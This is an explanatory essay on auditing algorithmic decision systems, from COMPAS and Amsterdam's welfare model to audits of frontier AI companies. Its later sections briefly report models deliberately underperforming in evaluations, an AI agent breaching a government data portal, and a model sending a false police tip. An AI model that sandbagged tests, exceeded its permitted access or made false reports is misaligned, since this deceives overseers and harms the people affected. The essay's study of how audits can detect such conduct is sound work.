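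The answers can differ. In the example, neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the state could use an accurate model and still refuse poorer teenagers far more often. Equal refusal rates would not make the model valid, because its developers used speeding violations as a stand-in for accidents and had no data on drivers under 16. Even if the state fixed all of this, it would still use other people's records to turn down a girl who drives well, and she might have no way to change the result except by moving house. Under the previous age limit, the state also judged people as a group, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive safely. But every teenager reaches the minimum age, and families can plan for it.

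### What legitimacy adds

In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (2023), Barocas and Narayanan, with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, ask whether an automated method is morally justifiable at all in a given situation. They want people to ask this before comparing how groups are treated, because making an unjust institution treat everyone equally can help to sustain it.

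Employers, lenders and welfare agencies rarely let one person decide however he or she likes. Because individual judgement is unreliable, they follow formal rules, give reasons and hear appeals. Barocas and colleagues think software should be compared with this kind of process, not with a lone decision-maker, as defenders of automated decisions often do when they reply that people are biased and hard to understand too. Software that replaces such a process should offer similar protections.

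These protections guard against arbitrary decisions. A decision can be arbitrary because officials treat similar people differently, or because they treat everyone consistently but without a good reason. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. An auditor who runs the same case through a tool twice and gets the same score has ruled out only inconsistency.

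What else the auditor should examine depends on what the software automates. Some programs apply rules that officials have already written. An auditor can compare the code with the rules and look for facts that the program cannot accept. In one system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. Other programs imitate past human decisions, such as teachers' marks for essays, and can make subjective judgements look objective. Programs such as COMPAS predict an outcome and derive the decision rule from data. This has an advantage, since officials must state what they want to predict, and a detail about a person counts only if it helps to predict that outcome.

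The stated target may still differ from the goal. One US health-care algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because their care cost less than that of equally ill patients of other races. If the health system wanted to help the sickest people, the target was a poor choice and could be replaced. If it only wanted to save money, the target suited its goal, and critics should object to the goal. An auditor who measured the disparity would get the same figure in both cases.

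Predicting well is not enough to make a detail acceptable to use. Many US states limit how far car insurers may count misfortunes such as a death in the family, which can make a claim more likely but are not the driver's fault. In serious cases, Barocas and colleagues expect decision-makers to justify their target, check the system's accuracy in use and give people a way to challenge decisions. Legitimacy in this sense therefore includes accuracy and validity as well as the decision-maker's entitlement to decide this way. Barocas and colleagues do not object to all automation. A bank that uses software to detect card fraud owes its customers much less justification, because the bank bears most of the cost of mistakes.

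### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals, when someone makes decisions about those individuals based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or uses software that copies past admissions decisions.

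Wang and colleagues list seven shortcomings that they think better engineering cannot easily fix:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not keep her.
2. The target is usually a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests for crimes.
3. The training data rarely match the place of use. One bail tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, but some courts that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in those data, so its thresholds lead them to detain too many people.
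4. Some outcomes are hard to predict by any method, since people commit some crimes on the spur of the moment.
5. Adjusting an algorithm to equalise results between groups does not change the conditions that made the groups differ.
6. Proper appeals require staff and explanations, which use up the savings that automation promised.
7. People adapt to the measure, as when job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement.

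The first of these can also mislead an auditor who checks accuracy. If a job centre gives less help to people whom its software expects to stay unemployed, more of them will stay unemployed, and the software will look more accurate than it is. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* discusses such self-fulfilling prophecies. Confusing risk with benefit is common elsewhere too. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that 31 of the algorithms it covered, just over half, predicted risk, and that their designers tended to treat the people at highest risk as the ones who should get support. The available support might help other people more.

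From these shortcomings, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers and the organisations using their tools should have to show that a system avoids all seven, rather than campaigners having to prove harm each time. The paper lists 27 questions, two to five for each shortcoming, that anyone can put to a developer. The standard for the answers depends on the case. A court that jails people needs a stronger justification than a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements, because the harm is greater and a defendant cannot go to another court.

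Wang and colleagues drew their evidence from 387 articles, reports and web pages, in which they found 47 possible examples. They chose eight consequential ones with enough documentation, including COMPAS, HireVue and the Allegheny child welfare tool, and checked each for all seven shortcomings. They found some evidence for all 56 combinations of tool and shortcoming, but rated it partial or circumstantial in 34. Of the 22 with concrete evidence, 12 concern COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied heavily. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to developers' secrecy, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers but does not show that a tool fails.

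### What the alternative would be

Several of the seven shortcomings also apply to people. A judge cannot foresee a spur-of-the-moment crime either, and most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Written rules also have faults. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, found that US housing authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. To use a predictive system, the authorities would have had to state their aim.

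Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But they point out that officials could test written rules too, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. They also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes another option, giving aid to whole groups, such as everyone in a neighbourhood, without ranking individuals. In a simple mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues, choosing individuals worked better only when the groups were fairly equal and the budget was large.

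The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have defended prediction more directly, arguing that many policy decisions are like deciding whether to take an umbrella. That decision only requires knowing whether it will rain, since carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that none of the cases they examined were like this, because officials also need to know what their intervention will do. A forecast that a defendant will miss court does not show whether jail, a text message or a lift to the courthouse is the best response.

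The published 2024 paper makes a milder claim than the draft. Its abstract replaces the phrase about presumptive illegitimacy with the charge that predictive optimization "fail[s] on its own terms". All four researchers later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that developers design and evaluate these systems as interventions. That would answer the objection about predictions and decisions, but it would require experiments and years of waiting for results.

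Wang and colleagues adopt no particular theory of legitimacy. They claim only that a system must at least achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, and they set aside objections to the institution itself, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice. This makes their argument easier to test, but it leaves open whether a tool that meets this standard is legitimate when people reject the practice it is used for.

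### More accurate face analysis

Face analysis comes close to being such a tool. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial programs for labelling faces by gender were less accurate for women with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM accepted the findings and promised improvements. According to Geiger and colleagues, Saving Face, a follow-up audit two years later, found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the same programs.

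Critics of policing used the findings but did not want face analysis made more accurate. They argued that greater accuracy would not break a cycle in which police deploy the technology mostly in minority neighbourhoods, closer watching there produces more records of suspicious activity, and those records then justify sending more officers.

Making a tool equally accurate for every group could even make matters worse. Suppose police photograph 1,000 people at a lawful protest, half of them Black and half white, and use software to try to name them all. The software can identify 90% of the white protesters and 60% of the Black ones. After an audit, the vendor raises the second figure to 90%, and the police can now name 150 more people, all of them Black. If the police had no right to collect these names, the improvement only increases the number of people they wrong. But if officers are looking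 for one armed robber, fewer false matches protect innocent people who resemble him. Gender Shades could not distinguish these cases because it tested programs apart from their use. It also tested how well they labelled gender, which is a different task from identifying a person.

The auditors knew this and warned, in their published answers to common questions, that even flawless technology "can still be abused" and that citizens should have a chance to decide whether to use it. Saving Face called its own accuracy test a "low bar not to be caught tripping over". The narrow result also served the wider debate by helping Buolamwini become a prominent expert who testified before Congress. Barocas and colleagues describe the risk in this strategy. Campaigners often attack a practice by showing bias, because that is easier to argue, and a company can then fix the bias and continue the practice.

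### Why COMPAS could be fair and unfair

In its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be mistakenly rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that this was the wrong measure. It had designed the tool so that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to face new charges.

Both sides could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows.

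| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Face new charges | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high-risk and face new charges | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high-risk but face no new charges | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of people without new charges rated high-risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's measure, because 75% of its high-risk ratings are correct in each group. It is unfair by ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate, because people in Group A who stay out of trouble are four times as likely to have a high-risk rating as people in Group B who do.

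The conflict comes from the difference in base rates, the share of each group that faces new charges. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of people with new charges whom the tool had rated high-risk, and *v* the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. The false positive rate is then *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*. In the example, *t* is 60% and *v* is 75% for both groups, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B. If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, the false positive rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or every high-risk rating is correct.

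A developer could equalise both disputed measures by letting *t* differ. If the tool rated only 100 people in Group A as high-risk and 75% of those ratings were still correct, the false positive rate would fall to 5%. But the tool would then miss 85% of the people in Group A who go on to face new charges, compared with 40% in Group B. Victims of crime in Group A's neighbourhoods might object to this new inequality.

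Computer scientists wrote many papers treating this as a mathematical puzzle. Green, the critic of human oversight policies, argued that the real disagreement was over what arrest records mean. Both measures count a new charge as proof of a new crime. Suppose that 500 people in each group commit another crime, and that police charge all 500 in Group A but only 200 in Group B. Every figure in the table stays the same, but the groups behave identically and policing accounts for the whole difference in base rates. An auditor could not tell from the records alone whether this had happened or Group A had committed more crime, and a better fairness formula would not help. The auditor would need other evidence, such as surveys of victims.

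The stakes also depend on what a court does with a high score. If the court responded with reminders and a free ride to the hearing, a false positive would cost a bus fare, and few people would argue about the false positive rate. The rate matters so much because the court may jail a person with a high score. Wang and colleagues suggest helping defendants attend court, or reconsidering money bail, instead of searching for a fairer score.

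Geiger and colleagues also cite a study relevant to validity, in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as the tool, which uses 137. If two facts are almost as predictive, a court has little reason to ask defendants about boredom or their childhood. Geiger and colleagues report that the legal challenges nonetheless failed because courts regarded the scores as recommendations, as in *Loomis*.

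### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems in Smart Check, a model that selected social assistance applications for investigation. Investigators could demand applicants' bank statements or visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The model used 15 details, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background, and staff could see how each detail affected the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city also carried out privacy and human rights assessments, and several employees would review a flagged application before anyone refused it.

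The city gave its code and test results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published figures for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The figures show the COMPAS conflict in a real system.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
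| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. After the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases, that gap nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

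The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, and the bias returned in a different form. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The city's more favourable account, in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

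It is hard to decide between these accounts because the model replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports also relied on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The extra investigations may simply have come from a threshold that was probably too low, since more than half of the past cases used for training had warranted investigation, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of the population on benefits. The city could have raised the threshold, but nobody has an equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

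### The objections that a fairer model could not answer

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council had told the city to stop. The council, a panel of residents and interest groups that advised the city on welfare, objected that using details such as year of birth was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

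The developers responded by removing variables that might discriminate and taking more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. These changes addressed the first objection and some of the concern about transparency, but they could not establish that the search was worth the intrusion, because a model that treats everyone equally can still intrude on all of them for too little benefit.

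In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had followed the project as an outside adviser, also recommended ending it, arguing that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The responsible alderman stopped the project that month, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The alderman's reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. By that reasoning, a pilot with equal error rates might have allowed Smart Check to continue even though the panel's objection about proportionality remained unanswered.

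Stopping the model did not make welfare checks fair either. Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers using the old process wrongly investigated women more often than men. According to the city's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the council abolished the panel in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly. *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (van Trigt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on all risk-profiling algorithms in government and for authorities to stop using them in the meantime.

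### Whether legitimacy is an auditor's business

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports the view that auditors should not judge legitimacy. An elected council ended it, and voters who disagreed could replace the council, but auditors are not elected. Courts can also hear both sides and order a remedy, as the Court of Appeal did when it ruled South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful.

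Auditors would lack a standard as well as a mandate. *Data Patching* (2026) observes that an audit needs an object to examine and a standard to judge it by, and that both are easier to supply for one bounded system. The impact ratio has a published threshold, but there is none for how much intrusion a welfare office may justify. Two competent auditors with different politics could examine the same police camera and reach opposite verdicts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives auditors the task of formally assuring that algorithms are legal, ethical and safe, but only legality has an authority that can settle disagreements.

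There is also a commercial danger in letting auditors who depend on paying clients certify legitimacy. A vendor could shop around for an auditor willing to certify that its product should exist, which would be worse than a narrow report on error rates.

On the other hand, people may read an auditor's silence as approval. The German Marshall Fund policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and let a company claim credit without doing the work. Such an audit can even excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that a poor audit of hiring or DNA software can lend credibility to a tool that does not work. The label fits less well when an auditor examines a narrow question carefully and states how narrow it was. But a client can still advertise the result without mentioning its limits,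 as pymetrics did when it called itself independently audited.

An audit can also be independent and harsh without addressing whether an institution should have the power to make the decisions at all. In 2020, a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned strongly criticised its handling of hate speech and misinformation. The auditors examined how the company used its power without questioning whether it should have it. The journalist Casey Newton, whom the German Marshall Fund quotes, pointed out that even if Facebook adopted every recommendation, one person would still oversee the communications of 1.73 billion people a day.

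Geiger and colleagues think this is a general problem. An audit that tests a tool against its official purpose works well if everyone accepts that purpose. If people dispute it, the auditor has in effect sided with the institution, especially when passing the audit is the main condition for using the tool. Courts and legislatures may not take up the question unprompted. COMPAS had been in use since 2001, yet many people first heard of such scores from ProPublica in 2016.

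Auditors can take a middle course by reporting facts that bear on legitimacy and leaving the verdict to others. Without giving an opinion on whether Amsterdam should score applicants, an auditor of Smart Check in 2022 could have reported how many irregular applications the city expected to find, how much personal data it would process to find them, and what cheaper methods it had tried. The auditor could also have reported that the Participation Council had objected on grounds that no bias test could address.

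If Wang and colleagues are right that a legitimate system must at least do what its developers promise, an auditor who finds that a system does not do so has evidence against its legitimacy. Finding such evidence is ordinary audit work and requires no special mandate. Keeping these promises does not establish legitimacy, however, so an auditor who finds that they have all been kept should not call the system legitimate on that basis.

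Choosing which facts to report is a judgement. An auditor who counts the money saved but not the home visits has helped one side, even if the auditor claims to be neutral. Asking the people affected which facts matter to them would reduce this problem but not remove it. Someone with authority must also be required to respond to the facts. The Participation Council gave public officials clear written advice to stop the Smart Check project, but the city still tested it on real applicants a year later, and the city council did not vote on the project's future until two years after the advice.

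## What auditors of AI companies count as the system

Amsterdam's Smart Check did one job for one city, so even people who disagreed about it agreed on which software they meant. Such agreement is harder with general-purpose models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can tutor a student, write code for a bank and rank CVs for an employer. In each product, its developer gives it different instructions and tools, such as a web browser, and adds filters that block some requests and answers. Staff monitor some uses more closely than others. The developer also runs unreleased models, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer gets.

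Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes, and it answers 100 of them. People who trick a model usually disguise what they want, and the disguise may also fool the company's filter. If the filter catches only 60 of these answers, 40 get through, eight times as many as expected if it had caught 95%, as it did with harmful answers in a separate test. A customer who has the model without the filter gets all 100. The same model therefore has a failure rate of 4% in the product with the filter and 10% in the product without it.

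An auditor could examine at least four different things:

| Object of the audit | What it includes | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained model without safeguards | What it can do and tends to do | Filters, users and monitoring |
| The product | The model with its instructions, tools and filters | What gets through in one configuration | Other configurations, and what people do with the answers |
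| The deployment | The product with its customers, users and monitoring staff | How people use and misuse it | Unreleased models and decisions inside the company |
| The company's controls | Rules, staff, records and decisions that cover all its models | Whether the company notices problems and fixes them | How dangerous each model is, unless the auditor also tests it |

### From a model's abilities to its effects on society

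Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide the evaluation of AI models into three layers, each adding more context. When the risk is misinformation, for example, evaluators at the capability layer measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the systemic impact layer, they study large-scale effects such as a loss of trust in the news, which depend partly on whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

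The framework, by researchers at Google DeepMind, borrows from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a complex system by testing each part for faults and adding up the results. This works poorly when people and software interact freely, because harm can come from the interaction even when no part has failed.

Evaluators have concentrated on the capability layer, but even there, the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues collected in 2023 covered less than one might expect from their number. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 60 looked only at text, and 17% tested the link between gender and occupation. A developer could run a dozen of these gender and occupation tests and learn nothing about how a model represents religion or disability.

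The upper layers are harder to test because some effects on users appear only after months, and evaluators may not be able to measure effects on society until a product is in wide use. The framework has no layer for the company itself, but Weidinger and colleagues treat evaluation as one part of a safety audit, which may also cover how the organisation is run.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which puts part of this approach into practice. Evaluators check whether an application can do what its developer claims, ask people to try to make it break its rules, and then watch how ordinary users interact with it. In one pilot task, the application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a harmless substitute for keeping confidential information secret.

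ARIA counts the application and its users as part of the system, not just the model, and its made-up tasks let evaluators compare different developers' applications. But hour-long chats with a test application cannot show what millions of users will do over a year, and the programme does not examine how a developer decides what to release.

### Access to more than the model's answers

An auditor's access limits which of these objects the audit can cover. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access, including black-box and white-box. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's inner workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can then attack the model more effectively,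 study how it reaches its answers, and train it further to see what it could be made to do.

"Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself: the developer's methods, code, documents and data, details of the deployment, and the results of internal evaluations. It helps an auditor decide what to test. If internal records show that a model behaved badly only when it could run code, an auditor with those records can start there, while one with only a chat window may never find the problem. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

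The people who wrote the documents may also have left something out, so an auditor who wants to know whether a safety team felt pressure to approve a release has to talk to the team, ideally without its managers present.

### Auditing the whole company

The most detailed proposal of 2026 puts the boundary around the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, address companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They want auditors to examine a company's models and products, its computing hardware and its governance together. Their main reason is that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and still mislead readers about the whole. They describe four ways in which this happens:

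- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere, perhaps inside the company or for a single customer.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product in use.
- Each component passes its own test, but the combination is unsafe. The reverse also happens, when strong safeguards keep the risk from a worrying model low.
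- The public product is secure, but the stored weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

These mistakes resemble the ones in hiring, where a screening tool could pass the four-fifths rule while the whole process failed it. But the stages of a hiring process are at least known, whereas an auditor of an AI company may not know that an unreleased model exists. Brundage and colleagues therefore include hardware in the system, because a company that cannot account for a large share of its computing power may be training or running something the auditor has not seen.

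Such an audit would be expensive, and Brundage and colleagues do not expect every auditor to see everything. They propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor typically sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The outputs of one system in several versions, with filters on and off; an organisation chart, written statements from the company and some key staff |
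| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, with authority to look into any concern |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect deliberate deception |

They recommend the first level for all developers of frontier models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even the first was rare when they wrote. In one of the few examples they found, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

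Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure against AI risks, so they could gain from the demand such audits would create. But the argument about partial audits doesn't depend on their motives, and the incidents of 2026 support it.

The proposal would have auditors examine a wide range of things but consider a narrower range of risks. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which belong to Weidinger and colleagues' third layer. Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against 300 recent entries in a database of AI incidents and found that the categories covered every serious case involving a frontier model. That is a reasonable check for accidents and crimes, but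 a gradual loss of skills is unlikely to appear in a database of incidents.

They also leave out companies that only use or resell someone else's model. If an employer ranks applicants with a general-purpose model, the audit of the developer will not cover the employer's impact ratios. Brundage and colleagues accept that such uses would need separate audits, and add that those audits would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

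### What six companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
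2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

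In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day they are to form the internal teams and announce how they will introduce the controls. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

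The wording leaves some doubt about what the auditors will examine. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work, so the controls are the object of the audit. But in the White House's December statement, the companies agree to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that is a different job, closer to ongoing testing of the models themselves. One auditor might read the company's alert logs and interview its security staff, while another might spend the same money attacking its newest model, and both could claim to have done what the company promised.

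The order of the deadlines is another problem. Companies have to choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because these standards are internal, an auditor may end up judging a company against rules it wrote after hiring the auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee could therefore review compliance in January without any outside findings.

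Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. It could also agree to a narrow scope that excludes the main risks, and customers might take its favourable report as endorsing the whole system. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another industry commentator argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, and strict qualifications would suit established firms. But the gaps are real, and critics found similar ones when HireVue and pymetrics paid for audits of their hiring software.

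News accounts of the accord and the December statement mention no rules on access or publication either. It is unclear whether auditors will see unreleased models or records of past incidents, or whether the public will learn what they find. The accord also names a limited set of subjects, and nothing in these accounts would lead an auditor to ask about discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

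### Two incidents that companies were slow to report

An auditor who tests only the model misses delays in detecting or reporting incidents, as two cases from 2026 show. In June an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported that October.

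A good model test might have shown that a model was prone to such actions, but it could not have shown how long the company would take to notice one or tell the people affected. Those delays depend on what the company logs, who reads the logs, and who is responsible for contacting a foreign government.

Understaffing alone can produce a delay of this length. Suppose a monitoring program raises 300 alerts a day, and staff can read 200, starting with the oldest. By day 120 the program has raised 36,000 alerts, and staff will not reach the last of them until day 180, two months later. The model and the monitoring program could both pass every test during this time. Understaffing may not have caused either company's delay, but an auditor could find out by comparing four dates: when the model acted, when the system raised an alert, when a person understood it, and when the company told those affected.

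The accord covers only part of this. The internal team must check detection, so the external auditor presumably assesses it too. But in Mascellino's account, reports go to the board committee, and there is no explicit duty to inform an outsider whom a model has harmed. Fixing a problem arguably includes telling its victims, but if a company doesn't interpret it that way, an auditor could find all four layers in order even if the company waits three months before calling anyone.

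The baseline audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend might not catch such delays either. Their proposal includes a company's procedures for responding to incidents, but adds information about previous incidents only at the second level of assurance. At the first level, an auditor might read a sensible reporting policy without learning how long the last report took.

### Good paperwork around a dangerous model

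Auditors who treat the whole company as the system risk checking its records instead of its models, because records are easier to check. Suppose a company requires its safety team to approve every release, and an auditor finds signed approvals for all 40 releases in a year. If the team's tests could not detect that one of the models can help someone make a biological weapon, the team followed the procedure and still approved a dangerous model. Solarova and colleagues made a similar complaint about audits of social media platforms.

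Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, quote the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that expects an audit produces the records that auditors like to see. This is partly a benefit, since Verma and colleagues report that many AI developers treat documentation as optional and keep poor records of their data. But staff who prepare records for the auditor have less time to look for faults in the model.

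Other industries have had the same trouble for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts concealed fraud, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which they blame partly on regulators who let Boeing certify too much of its own work. The accord has only six signatories, and each will choose its own auditor, so the market for audits under it will also have a few large clients.

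This is a strong reason to test the model directly in any audit of a company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the model's outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is insufficient, but they do not call it useless, so the two positions are compatible.

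Besides leaving out the company, tests have other limits. Their results apply only to the version and settings that the auditor received, and some models may deliberately underperform during evaluation. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The second level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose combines the two approaches. Auditors would repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations instead of reading the summary, look for deliberate underperformance, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They would also ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice and compare the answers with the written policy. This takes months. Under the accord's wording, an auditor could assess a company's controls without querying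 a model.

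## Methods for drawing and disclosing a boundary

Under the White House accord, each auditor must decide what an AI company's "controls" include. Auditors of welfare and housing software face a similar choice, usually with a smaller budget. Safety engineers, planners and community researchers have developed methods for making the choice deliberately and explaining it afterwards.

Suppose a council has 5,000 households on its housing list and about 400 homes to let each year. Software gives every household a score from 0 to 100, based on an online form, medical letters and council records. When a home becomes vacant, the council offers it to the highest-scoring household it suits. A housing officer can change a score, but only with a written justification and a manager's signature. The council hires an auditor to find out whether disabled applicants get fair treatment.

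### Tracing how control can fail

The auditor could begin with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst needs documents and interviews with people who know the system, and goes through four steps, returning to earlier ones as the picture improves:

1. Name the losses to prevent. Here the main loss is that a household in urgent need misses a home that should have gone to it.
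2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. Councillors set priorities, managers turn them into weights, the software calculates scores and officers adjust them. Appeals and complaints carry information back up.
3. List the ways each action could be unsafe. An officer might fail to raise a score, raise the wrong one, or raise the right one too late.
4. Work out how that could happen. Perhaps the software recalculates scores only once a month, so a new medical letter waits two weeks on average, while the council lets about 15 homes. An officer could correct the score immediately but may prefer to wait rather than ask for a signature.

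The auditor ends up with a diagram and a list of specific failures to look for. The auditor could find the delay by comparing the dates on the letters with the dates of the new scores, but not by feeding test applications into the software, because those would already have the medical evidence attached.

STPA does not estimate how often failures happen. It also depends on what people tell the analyst, who cannot draw parts of the system that nobody mentions.

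### The caseworker's "final say" in a Dutch benefits tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers wrote from the law and does not learn from past cases. The team drew a first map, mainly from Avola's entry in the municipality's public register of algorithms. They then gave the map to six people: two municipal staff, two researchers from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two staff of civil society organisations.

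Each participant spent 40 minutes alone with the map and 11 questions, such as what was missing and where they would place themselves. They then compared notes and kept adding to the map for another 40 minutes. The researchers merged the six maps into one and used it for the full analysis.

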